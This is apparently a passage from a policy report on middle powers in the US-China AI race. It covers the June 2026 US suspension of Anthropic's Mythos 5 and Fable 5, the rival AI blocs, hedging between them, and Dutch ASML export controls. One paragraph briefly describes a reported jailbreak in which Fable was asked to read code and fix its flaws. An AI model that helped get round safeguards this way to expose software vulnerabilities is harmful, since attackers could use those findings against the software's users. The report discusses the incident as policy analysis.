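The matrix also doesn't specify whether the United States and China treat AI mainly as a weapon or mainly as something to sell. In his 2025 essay, Leicht expects the two approaches to have very different results. If both countries restrict access to their best models, a middle power has to pick a patron and prove that it can guard secrets. If both want customers, it needs only a good source of revenue and may be able to bargain with each. The hardest case is one where the United States restricts access while China sells cheaply, because a country that chose the cheaper supplier could later need the better American models for its security.

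Carnegie's matrix is a guide to how middle powers can protect themselves. It treats the speed of AI progress as outside their control, so a government that wants to change that speed needs a separate way to judge whether it is succeeding.

### A test of effect

A government that claims to have influenced the race should be able to answer six questions, and it will answer them more honestly if it writes down the first two answers before it acts:

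- What outcome did it want? "Safer AI" is too vague. "American and Chinese developers let outsiders test their models before release" describes something that particular companies either do or don't do.
- Which indicator would show it? Signatures and meetings measure the government's own activity. The date of a training run, or the number of models that inspectors receive, measures what the racers do.
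- What would have happened otherwise? Nobody can observe this counterfactual, but earlier plans and forecasts made before the event help to estimate it.
- Does the timing fit? The cause has to come before the effect, and early enough for officials to have acted on it.
- What else could explain the change? Early in 2026 Trump dropped his demand to own Greenland. *How to survive a predatory world order* attributes this both to a ferocious reaction in financial markets and to Europe's readiness to retaliate on trade, so the retreat alone doesn't show how much European unity achieved.
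- Did it last? South Korea's waivers gave its companies time to plan, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

Evaluators should start from the pessimists' assumption that the policy had no effect, because the government that paid for it has a strong incentive to conclude that it worked. To test a policy meant only for protection, they can ask the same questions about the country's own hospitals or banks instead of the racers.

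### The test applied to September 2026

On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese officials pledged to hold talks on AI. The next day, 20 countries and the European Union, led by Finland and Norway, issued their call for common rules. The United States and China announced their AI dialogue on 25 September, and Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The order matters because the pledge to hold talks came before the call, so the call cannot be assumed to have produced the dialogue. Nor does the accord's later date show that the call produced it.

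The dates rule out part of that story. The published call did not cause the pledge to hold talks, because the pledge came a day earlier, and Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to open a dialogue. The call also did not start the debate about slowing AI down. Amodei's essay had appeared on 12 September, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for Carnegie, took up the question three days later.

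But a public statement usually follows weeks of private diplomacy. The dates don't rule out that Finnish or Norwegian diplomats pressed Washington and Beijing for talks before 20 September, or that the call influenced the details of what the two governments announced on the 25th or what the companies signed on the 29th. Xi's planned visit to Washington could also have influenced the call, if the signatories timed it for the visit.

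After the agreement in May and the pledge on the 20th, the two governments would probably have announced something during the visit even without the call, which limits how much the call could have affected the announcement. If the chance of an announcement without the call was, for illustration, 90%, the call could have added at most ten percentage points. An analyst who credits the call with much more has to explain why an announcement was so uncertain without it.

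The content of the agreements is better evidence of outside influence than their existence. The signatories wanted compulsory testing before deployment, and neither the dialogue nor the accord requires it. The accord does provide for outside auditors, which is closer to what the signatories asked for. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators in, so the idea may not have come from Helsinki or Oslo. The summer's hacking incidents could also explain the agreements, since they gave both the companies and the White House a reason to act.

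Any effect on the dialogue would also have to last, and the dialogue's November exchange was still unconfirmed in early December. Rachman concluded that "nothing of significance was agreed" at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, two months after the call. The accord had at least led OpenAI to sign contracts with outside assessors by then, but no public evidence connects those contracts to the call.

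The evidence shows no effect of the call on the United States or China, although it can't prove there was none. Drafts of the dialogue or the accord from before and after 21 September could change that finding, especially if only the later drafts used wording from the call. Notes from an official who raised the call in the negotiations could also change it.

The call may do better if judged by whether it helps middle powers coordinate. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as "just a call to action" but also as a promising sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate. Evidence of coordination would be joint action by the signatories, such as sharing test results or refusing the same unsafe model. If Finland and Norway organise another call, they could first ask American and Chinese officials what they already plan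 to agree on, then compare the answers with any later agreement.

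## Securing access by aligning with one power or dealing with both

Most governments behind in the AI race cannot soon replace the foreign models they use, so they need a reliable supplier, whatever they hope to do about the race. In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly the supply can stop.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. They can help attackers as well as defenders, so the company offers them only to selected organisations. About 50 received an early version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. At the beginning of June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It did not publish a full list. *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries*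 (Arora, 2026) gives the countries named in press reports, including India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Germany.

Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5, again for selected users, and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

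The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable. CNN learned that Amazon had reported it, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

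The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare, a legal site, explains that these letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had sent many before, but Just Security, another legal site, calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

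The order may have exceeded the department's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, whereas the order also covered Britons and Japanese. Fable's users receive answers, not the model itself, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has exported the model. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lawfare is less sceptical and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. One company sued the government on 23 June. For an ally that depends on the service, the order's speed matters more than its legality, because a letter can stop a model in one evening and a court needs much longer to restart it.

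On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. These were reportedly major American companies and government agencies (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after the public had been without Fable for nearly three weeks.

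Accounts differ on how much access the foreign partners in Project Glasswing lost. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations had to give up Mythos 5. But Anthropic's announcement of the programme was about Mythos Preview, and the company said on 12 June that all its models except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 remained available. Some partners may therefore have kept access to Mythos Preview, the older version, throughout.

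### How allies reacted

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. French President Emmanuel Macron told them that widening access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so that they could protect critical infrastructure. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

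The leaders discussed a scheme that would let trusted partners outside the United States use advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The summit ended without agreement on the scheme, and Clubic reports that Washington also turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

Britain's experience is the most discouraging for a country that hopes to earn access through goodwill. Its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch. On 10 June, Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that the telecoms company BT had publicly joined the programme. The order came two days later and made no exception for Britain. When asked in the House of Lords about the country's dependence on American companies, a minister said Britain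 would build strength in "technologies that no one else can do without", which is a policy of holding chokepoints.

Changing to another American supplier might not have helped, because the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Domestic politics may also have contributed to the order. Anthropic had been at odds with the White House for much of the year, and Amodei handed the lead in the negotiations to another co-founder, according to RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls*. No evidence shows that the quarrel caused the order, but a foreign ministry that relies on one American company has a stake in that company's standing with the president.

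### The two blocs

Both leading powers offer longer-lasting ties than a supply contract. Members of the American-led Pax Silica, including Kazakhstan and South Korea, hope for technology partnerships, high-tech manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains.

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which has 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia. Indonesia has also joined, and Singapore is considering it. Members hope for a voice in regional and global AI standards. As Business Standard describes them, neither offer guarantees a supply of frontier models.

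Washington and Beijing set different conditions for membership. The US State Department has said that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives" that promote a rival vision of AI. The word "substantively" lets Washington decide whether a signature is enough to disqualify a country or whether the country would have to do more, such as adopt Chinese standards. Beijing advertises openness and accepted Kazakhstan as a founder even though Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica.

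According to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, the difference arises because the United States can draw on a network of allies, while China still has to win countries over. If he is right, China's openness is partly a way to recruit members, and it may not last once the organisation is well established.

At the G7 lunch, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada supported the idea, but it led to no binding agreement, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

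Governments in five countries have positioned themselves differently. The last column is an inference from the June order, the State Department's warning and American chip controls.

| Country | Position | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Relies on American frontier models and helps to test them | Sudden loss of access |
| Japan | Aligned with the United States on chips and standards, but open to cheap Chinese models for low-risk work | Loss of the best American models |
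| Saudi Arabia | Has a deal for advanced Nvidia chips and a local company whose platform runs on an open Chinese model | Conditions on American chips |
| Indonesia | Belongs to the Chinese organisation and wants to choose "the best system" from either side | Exclusion from American partnerships |
| Kazakhstan | Belongs to both blocs | An American demand to leave one of them |

### A bilateral access deal

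A government that needs frontier models for a few critical purposes can try to negotiate access for named institutions. It has to negotiate with the US government as well as the company, because an export order overrides a company's promise to keep a service running. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review clauses on export control, suspension, termination and force majeure (events that excuse a party from performing). Such clauses can settle who pays when a model is withdrawn, but they cannot restore access to it.

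The Commerce letter of 26 June offers a pattern for a better deal. It let the organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. Before the next crisis, a government could ask for a similar list that includes its grid operator, central bank and cyber agency. The deal should also cover successor models, because permission to use Mythos 5 will help little once attackers have something better. A notice period would give engineers time to move to a substitute.

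Washington will want something in return for access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that Europe tie access to investment in data centres and back its contracts with credible threats over trade, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He doubts that Europe could build models to match Mythos or Fable. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin instead wants Europe to develop and run its own models, because the Americans can switch theirs off at any time. Both assume that Europe cannot rely on a promise of access alone.

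A deal can fail visibly if access is revoked, but it can also get worse without any announcement if new models reach the country's institutions months after American customers get them, or if the list of approved users is never extended. A ministry can detect this by recording when Americans and its own cyber agency could first use each new model.

### Equal commercial terms

A country with little to trade can ask for the same prices and release dates as any other customer, with no discrimination by nationality. The Commission complained in June about unequal terms. Macron also argues for equal terms, by appealing to the self-interest of American companies that want to sell abroad.

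The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic did not try to sort customers by nationality, so everyone, including Americans, lost access to the models for two weeks. Americans therefore had their own reasons to want access restored. That may have shortened the cut-off, though no evidence shows why Commerce relented.

This accidental protection may not last. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and whether those users can reach a restricted model directly or through other software. Once suppliers can separate Americans from everyone else, Washington can cut off foreigners with much less harm to its own citizens. The relief of 26 June already had some of this effect, since it reached listed American organisations first.

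Europe could try to write equal treatment into law. The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act aims to prevent the EU's access to strategically important AI from depending on the discretion of foreign states. Such a law can change what European governments buy and where companies build data centres, but it cannot override a US government order to an American company.

Technology may limit what such orders can achieve. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because the software was soon freely available around the world and the controls mainly hurt American companies. Solicitors Journal gives two reasons why restrictions on AI might not fail in the same way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, and a user who obtained a copy of a frontier model would still need a data centre to run it. Cheap open models ease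 both constraints for ordinary uses, but they are less useful to a bank that needs the newest defences.

Price is a separate risk, and the events of June provide no evidence about it. Once ministries had built their software around a service, the supplier could keep it running but charge more each year. The warning sign would be a rising bill for the same amount of work while other customers' prices fall. A ministry can guard against this by testing a cheaper model on its real tasks before each renewal. If the cheaper model does the job, the supplier has a reason to moderate its price, and if it fails, the ministry knows how dependent it has become on the supplier.

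### Joining one bloc

Alignment with the United States may bring earlier access. Press lists of the countries in Anthropic's June extension include Japan but not Indonesia, Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan. However, the lists are incomplete, since they omit Britain even though BT took part. They also include India, which is not a US treaty ally. Anthropic also chose organisations for other reasons, such as their security and role in critical infrastructure. The pattern is consistent with alignment bringing earlier access but does not prove it.

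Alignment did not protect American allies from the cut-off in June. The order applied to nationals of close allies as it did to everyone else, and three days of talks among the leaders of seven democracies did not produce an exemption. Leicht and Winter-Levy argue that Britain and Germany may still need to align with the United States, because they depend on American companies for data centres and chips. Winter-Levy and other Carnegie colleagues also expect American restrictions to become more aggressive if AI advances quickly. An ally would then be choosing the United States for lack of a better supplier, and should expect little influence over the terms.

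Joining China's side has different attractions, because Chinese developers publish many open-weight models and Beijing pays for some of the infrastructure. AidData, a research laboratory at William & Mary in Virginia, has found Chinese official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya are among the top recipients. The number of countries is a poor measure of how much control China has over their AI, because it leaves out the amount of money and includes projects that "enable" AI but might have many other uses.

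Such help can reduce dependence on the United States while creating dependence on China. A ministry can run a published Chinese model indefinitely, but it needs new versions to keep up. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on companies to continue releasing them. Equipment bought with a loan can also stop being useful before the loan is repaid.

Growing dependence on a patron is harder to notice than a cut-off because every service keeps working. A government in either bloc can track it by counting each year how many essential services have a tested substitute from another supplier. If that number falls while use of AI rises, the country is losing its ability to leave its patron.

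### Hedging

Hedging is popular because the United States has the best chips and models, while China has cheaper models that users can run themselves. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told Business Standard.

Kazakhstan has gone further than most in dealing with both powers. It has minerals that AI hardware requires and cheap electricity for data centres. In 2026 its government signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley". Local officials say that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The first sum is the maximum for a future project and the second is one year's investment across the economy, so they are not comparable, but they show why the government would not want to give up either partner. Masalimova calls Kazakhstan's position "very precarious".

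Saudi Arabia hedges by combining American and Chinese technology. It buys American chips, while Humain, a Saudi AI company, has built a platform on an open Chinese model. Humain could keep using that model even if its developer stopped publishing new versions. Saudi access to chips is less secure, because the United States can restrict further deliveries.

Japan's approach is more modest and probably easier to copy. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, expects Japan to accept Chinese models for "lower-risk applications" while staying aligned with the United States on security. A government taking this approach might run routine translation on a Chinese open-weight model in its own data centre and use an American model to search for flaws in its power grid.

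To make such a division work, officials need to know which systems depend on which supplier. Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies after the June order also suits governments. Officials should trace indirect as well as direct connections, since a ministry may buy an ordinary office program that sends requests to a restricted model. They should then choose a substitute for each use and check that it meets the same legal and security requirements. Two contracts give little protection if every critical system has been tested with only one of the models.

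Hedging fails when one power forces a country to choose. That power could expel the country from its bloc, attach conditions to chips, or delay a licence. Under the American rule of 16 November 2026 on rented compute, individual data centres also face this choice. An Indonesian operator that wants more American chips may turn Chinese customers away, even if the Indonesian government has taken no side. If such refusals increased, they would be an early sign that hedging was becoming impossible, well before any government had to withdraw from an organisation.

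Kazakhstan is the clearest test of the State Department's warning, which describes its situation almost exactly but does not expel it. Other countries will learn that they can ignore the warning if Washington tolerates Kazakhstan's double membership, or that they might also have to choose if Kazakhstan has to leave the Chinese organisation.

### Whether hedging slows the race or feeds it

A country may succeed at hedging and still make the race more dangerous. There are plausible arguments in both directions.

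Hedging could slow the race by reducing the winner's advantage. If Indonesia and Saudi Arabia keep buying from both powers, the one with the weaker models keeps some customers and influence. Hedging also keeps each power from forming a closed bloc of countries that its rival could see as a threat. A government on good terms with both can more easily carry messages between them after an accident.

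When both powers want to win over the same country, each has a reason to offer it better models, cheaper chips or more generous loans. If the country favors whichever power shows it the most capable model, developers have another reason to hurry. Dealing with both powers can also narrow the capability gap between them, for example when a country buys American chips and rents them to Chinese developers. A closer race could make both powers more fearful.

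The effect of dealing with both powers probably depends on how a country divides its AI spending between them. Suppose a government promises 60% to a supplier from one power and 40% to a supplier from the other for five years. Neither supplier gains much from releasing a new model three months early. If the government instead gives all its spending each year to whichever supplier has the best model, those three months could decide the whole contract. A fixed split therefore reduces the reward for speed, while a yearly contest increases it. This follows from the logic of Gan's model, but nobody has tested it on government purchases.

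There is almost no direct evidence that third countries' choices between the United States and China speed up or slow down the race. The two powers do compete for partners. China finances AI projects across much of the developing world, Nvidia is involved in Kazakhstan's data centres, and the State Department has tried to stop countries from joining both sides. But none of this shows that an American or Chinese developer started a training run earlier, or spent less time testing a model, because of a decision by Kazakhstan or Indonesia. There is also no known case of either power slowing down because third countries refused to take sides.

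The closest thing to evidence concerns losing access rather than dealing with both powers. While Fable and Mythos were unavailable in June, some technology executives and investors worried that the United States was giving Chinese developers valuable time to catch up. These were opinions about a cut-off that lasted less than three weeks, and several of the people who gave them may have had money at stake. It would be more useful to know how many foreign customers moved to Chinese models in June and how many returned in July. If many moved and stayed, that would suggest that cutting off allies strengthens China, and would give American officials a selfish reason to keep supplying those allies.

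A government therefore has no good reason to present hedging as a contribution to peace between the two powers, or to reject it on the grounds that it feeds the race. It can judge hedging by whether its own services keep running. Where it has a choice, it can also avoid the most doubtful forms, such as renting large clusters to frontier model developers or promising its whole market to whichever company is ahead.

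## Using control of chips, machines and materials

A country that can offer only money and goodwill may lose access to a frontier model in one evening, as American allies found in June 2026. A few middle powers also make things that the leading developers can't easily buy elsewhere, and could threaten to withhold them. The Netherlands has the strongest position of this kind, and its licensing of chipmaking machines is the best available test of how much leverage that gives a country.

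### The supply chain of an AI chip

An American company such as Nvidia usually designs the chip. Manufacturing it can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The factory first coats a polished silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process layer by layer. Finally, packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory.

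The smallest chip features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a longer wavelength. The best of them, called immersion machines, focus the light through a film of water and can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. ASML also dominates the market for immersion machines, and its only competitor outside China is Japan's Nikon.

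Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage of the AI supply chain is by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000.

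| Stage | Main holders among middle powers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss, Germany | 100% |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | About 92% for Taiwan, from a 2021 source |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Close to 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korean companies | Three companies worldwide supply almost everything |
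| Wafers and photoresist | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Japan | Large, but divided among several companies |

China also has chokepoints, earlier in the supply chain. It produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and refines most of the supply of several other minerals.

Akimitsu also explains why a supplier can't exert much pressure by raising prices. Each input makes up so little of the finished product's cost that even a steep increase barely changes what the buyer pays. A government that wants to influence the United States or China therefore has to threaten to stop the supply.

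### Slowing one rival: the Dutch licences

The Netherlands has restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in several stages. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, his government withdrew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). ASML says it has never shipped one there. In July 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that one might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every machine remotely.

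China could still buy immersion DUV machines. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of a study by Dylan, a former policy official at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the negotiations over those machines and draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to follow. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and in June the Dutch adopted controls on ASML's best immersion machines. The rule covered machines that align each new layer of a chip with the previous one to within 1.5 nanometres.

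The controls had a large gap at first. In September 2023 the Dutch issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted machines until January 2024, and Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy. ASML reportedly sent them 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. American officials complained, and on 1 January 2024 ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) announced that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence for two of the models.

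The United States had meanwhile extended its own rules to two less precise machines, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced chip factories. In September 2024 the Dutch adopted a matching licence requirement, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted "for our security", according to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*, but the United States was already blocking exports of both models to Chinese customers.

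### What the refusals did to Chinese chipmaking

Without EUV machines, Chinese factories must make advanced chips with DUV, which takes more steps and creates more chances for error. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor, was the best chip made in China when it launched in late 2025. Kwang and Lee report in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the research company SemiAnalysis judged that it performed like the processor of a leading Android phone from three years earlier. A phone processor's performance is only a rough guide to that of AI chips, but the same factories and machines limit both.

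China's progress towards replacing ASML varies greatly by type of machine:

- Etching and deposition (removing and adding material) are its strengths, and Chinese toolmakers already have large sales in both.
- In DUV lithography, Chinese production is about five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Reports that China has begun "mass production" of immersion machines should be read with that number in mind.
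- In EUV lithography, a team that included former ASML engineers reportedly completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. As of October 2026 it could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, showed an EUV light source in autumn 2026 and claimed an output of 15 watts, but the demonstration unit wasn't switched on. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. ASML's American supplier Cymer had reached about 11 watts in 2012, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* says the start-up probably measures its output at an earlier point in the light's path, where the reading is higher.

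Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Several participants in a discussion summarised in CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* said China is closer to two years than ten behind the United States in chip equipment. Both could be right, because the second estimate covers all chipmaking equipment and China is much further behind in EUV than in etching.

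The Dutch refusals to license exports of EUV machines probably helped to keep Chinese chips behind, but their share of the effect is unknown. American controls on chips, software and other equipment were in force for much of the same period. EUV machines are also the hardest in the supply chain to build, so China would probably have lagged in making them anyway. The refusals prevented it from buying them instead.

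### Whose decision it was

Casteels concludes that the Netherlands imposed every restriction on ASML under American pressure. Dylan's interviews support this. One former American official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

The Dutch appeared to win a concession from the United States. They had complained that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV, and the American controls of October 2022 restricted those same tools. US officials described the controls as a down payment on Dutch cooperation. But Dylan argues that the United States would not have imposed the controls unless it also expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and that the two governments had agreed on the apparently slow Dutch timetable in advance.

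The United States could have imposed its rules on ASML from the start under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Former officials who were asked why they had waited mostly cited the value of alliances, and some had worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None mentioned the risk that the Dutch might retaliate by withholding ASML's machines. The officials were recalling events after leaving office, and some now wish they had pushed harder, but any who had feared Dutch retaliation would have had little reason to hide it.

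Dutch chipmaking machines affected the AI race, mainly by widening the capability gap, but the Dutch government rarely decided how they would affect it. The case is much better evidence that a large state can act through a small one than that a small state can change the race.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to match American controls. If they refused, the United States could impose the controls itself, including on the repair of machines already in China. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, and the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch have lobbied in Washington and sought European support,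 but they have not publicly threatened to withhold machines from American factories.

These licences and the waivers South Korea obtained for its chipmakers are not examples of a middle power using an AI chokepoint on its own initiative. Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking chemicals come closer, but they targeted South Korea and had nothing to do with AI.

### What it would take to slow one rival

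A government that chose to repeat the Dutch policy could learn from its gaps. It would define the forbidden machines by measurable performance, as the Dutch did, so that a machine sold under a new model name would still be covered. It would apply the rule as soon as it was announced, because months of warning let customers stockpile. It would also have to bring other suppliers, such as Nikon, under the same restrictions before they took the lost orders.

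Restricting repairs may now matter more than restricting new sales. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But more than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and without the company's maintenance their output of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. To stop that maintenance, a government needs the power to require licences for services, software updates and spare parts as well as machines.

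ASML would bear the first cost of a full ban on servicing. Its finance chief estimates that the ban would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be almost €5 billion a year. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. Part of the loss is therefore already happening. China could also retaliate against European businesses there or restrict supplies of the minerals it refines.

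### Bargaining for access

The second use of this control is to influence a supplier of AI rather than a rival. In the basic bargain, which Forethought calls "chips for frontier access", the middle powers keep supplying hardware and the United States keeps its models available to them.

A government would first check whether its law allows it to refuse an export to an ally. In the EU, export control is a national power, so the Netherlands can license ASML's sales without other members' consent, but no European body can use those sales to bargain on its behalf. The Dutch have justified their controls by citing the military use of advanced chips in China. They would need a different justification to withhold machines from TSMC or Intel in response to Dutch hospitals losing access to an AI model. A government would then agree a plan with the company, stockpile whatever the United States might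 cut off in return, and privately tell US officials which institutions needed access and by when. Delaying one licence would be a more believable first step than an embargo.

A Dutch threat to withhold ASML's EUV machines would be dangerous because ASML depends on the United States. It builds the machines' light source in San Diego and makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If Washington withheld the light source, ASML could not finish the machines. ASML also earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue in Europe. Brookings lists other ways Washington could respond, including conditions on advanced AI chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. It advises middle powers to make the mutual dependence visible enough that both sides hold back, and not to use their supply positions to apply pressure at all.

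Dylan sets three conditions for real leverage. The other side must be unable to replace the product easily, it must lose more from a cut-off than the supplier does, and the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition, but not the other two as long as it faces the United States alone. That is a good reason to coordinate with Germany, Japan and South Korea before a crisis.

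Forethought worries that once the United States has superintelligence, it may no longer need foreign chips and could break the bargain. Forethought therefore suggests that allies demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access. It is hard to see why the United States would agree, and in a crisis the switches could themselves start a war.

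### Slowing both powers

To slow the race as a whole, a middle power would have to restrict what both the United States and China can build. China already receives no new EUV machines, so an embargo on all of them would fall almost entirely on the factories that make American chips, and the capability gap would narrow. An even-handed policy would also have to cover the DUV machines, repairs and memory that Chinese developers still depend on.

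It would also work slowly, because existing factories would keep making chips and existing data centres would keep training models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the effect would come from chips no longer improving, since companies need each new generation to stay at the frontier.

A milder version would attach conditions to sales instead of stopping them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and processors, packaging and server assembly, and supplies such as EUV machines. Inspectors could recognise today's AI chips partly by how much high-bandwidth memory they have. South Korea could require buyers to report where its memory ends up, and the Netherlands could require factories that buy its EUV machines to keep records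 of the AI chips they print. These records would not slow anyone by themselves, but two powers that wanted a limit could use them to check each other's compliance.

A country restricting supplies of chips, machines or materials would need legal powers that cover allies as well as China, and would justify the restrictions by the danger of the technology rather than the identity of the buyer. A company could lose nearly all its business in advanced chips. The United States and China would both have reason to retaliate, and each could offer to protect the supplying country if it abandoned the effort. A country acting alone would be unlikely to withstand this pressure, so most such proposals are part of plans for joint sanctions.

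### Whether the leaders will replace their suppliers

The main objection to all three uses is that using leverage weakens it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says leverage in the AI supply chain may be "a depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before the other side finds another supplier. The blogger guywj adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that the country's own industry may also suffer, because founders may avoid starting companies in a country that uses its best firms as leverage against others.

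China is trying to replace ASML, but the record suggests that a strong chokepoint can last a long time. If China's EUV project produces chips in 2030, as people close to it expect, that will be eleven years after the Dutch withdrew the export licence. ASML and its partners needed more than 20 years to develop the light source. China has the advantage of knowing that such a machine can work, but it still has to make one reliable enough for a factory.

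China is already trying to replace ASML's chipmaking machines, and a middle power that restricts China adds to that effort. The United States has had little reason to replace them because the Netherlands has never cut it off. An explicit threat to do so would give it a reason, so a middle power that bargains with Washington this way may prompt the United States to start its own effort.

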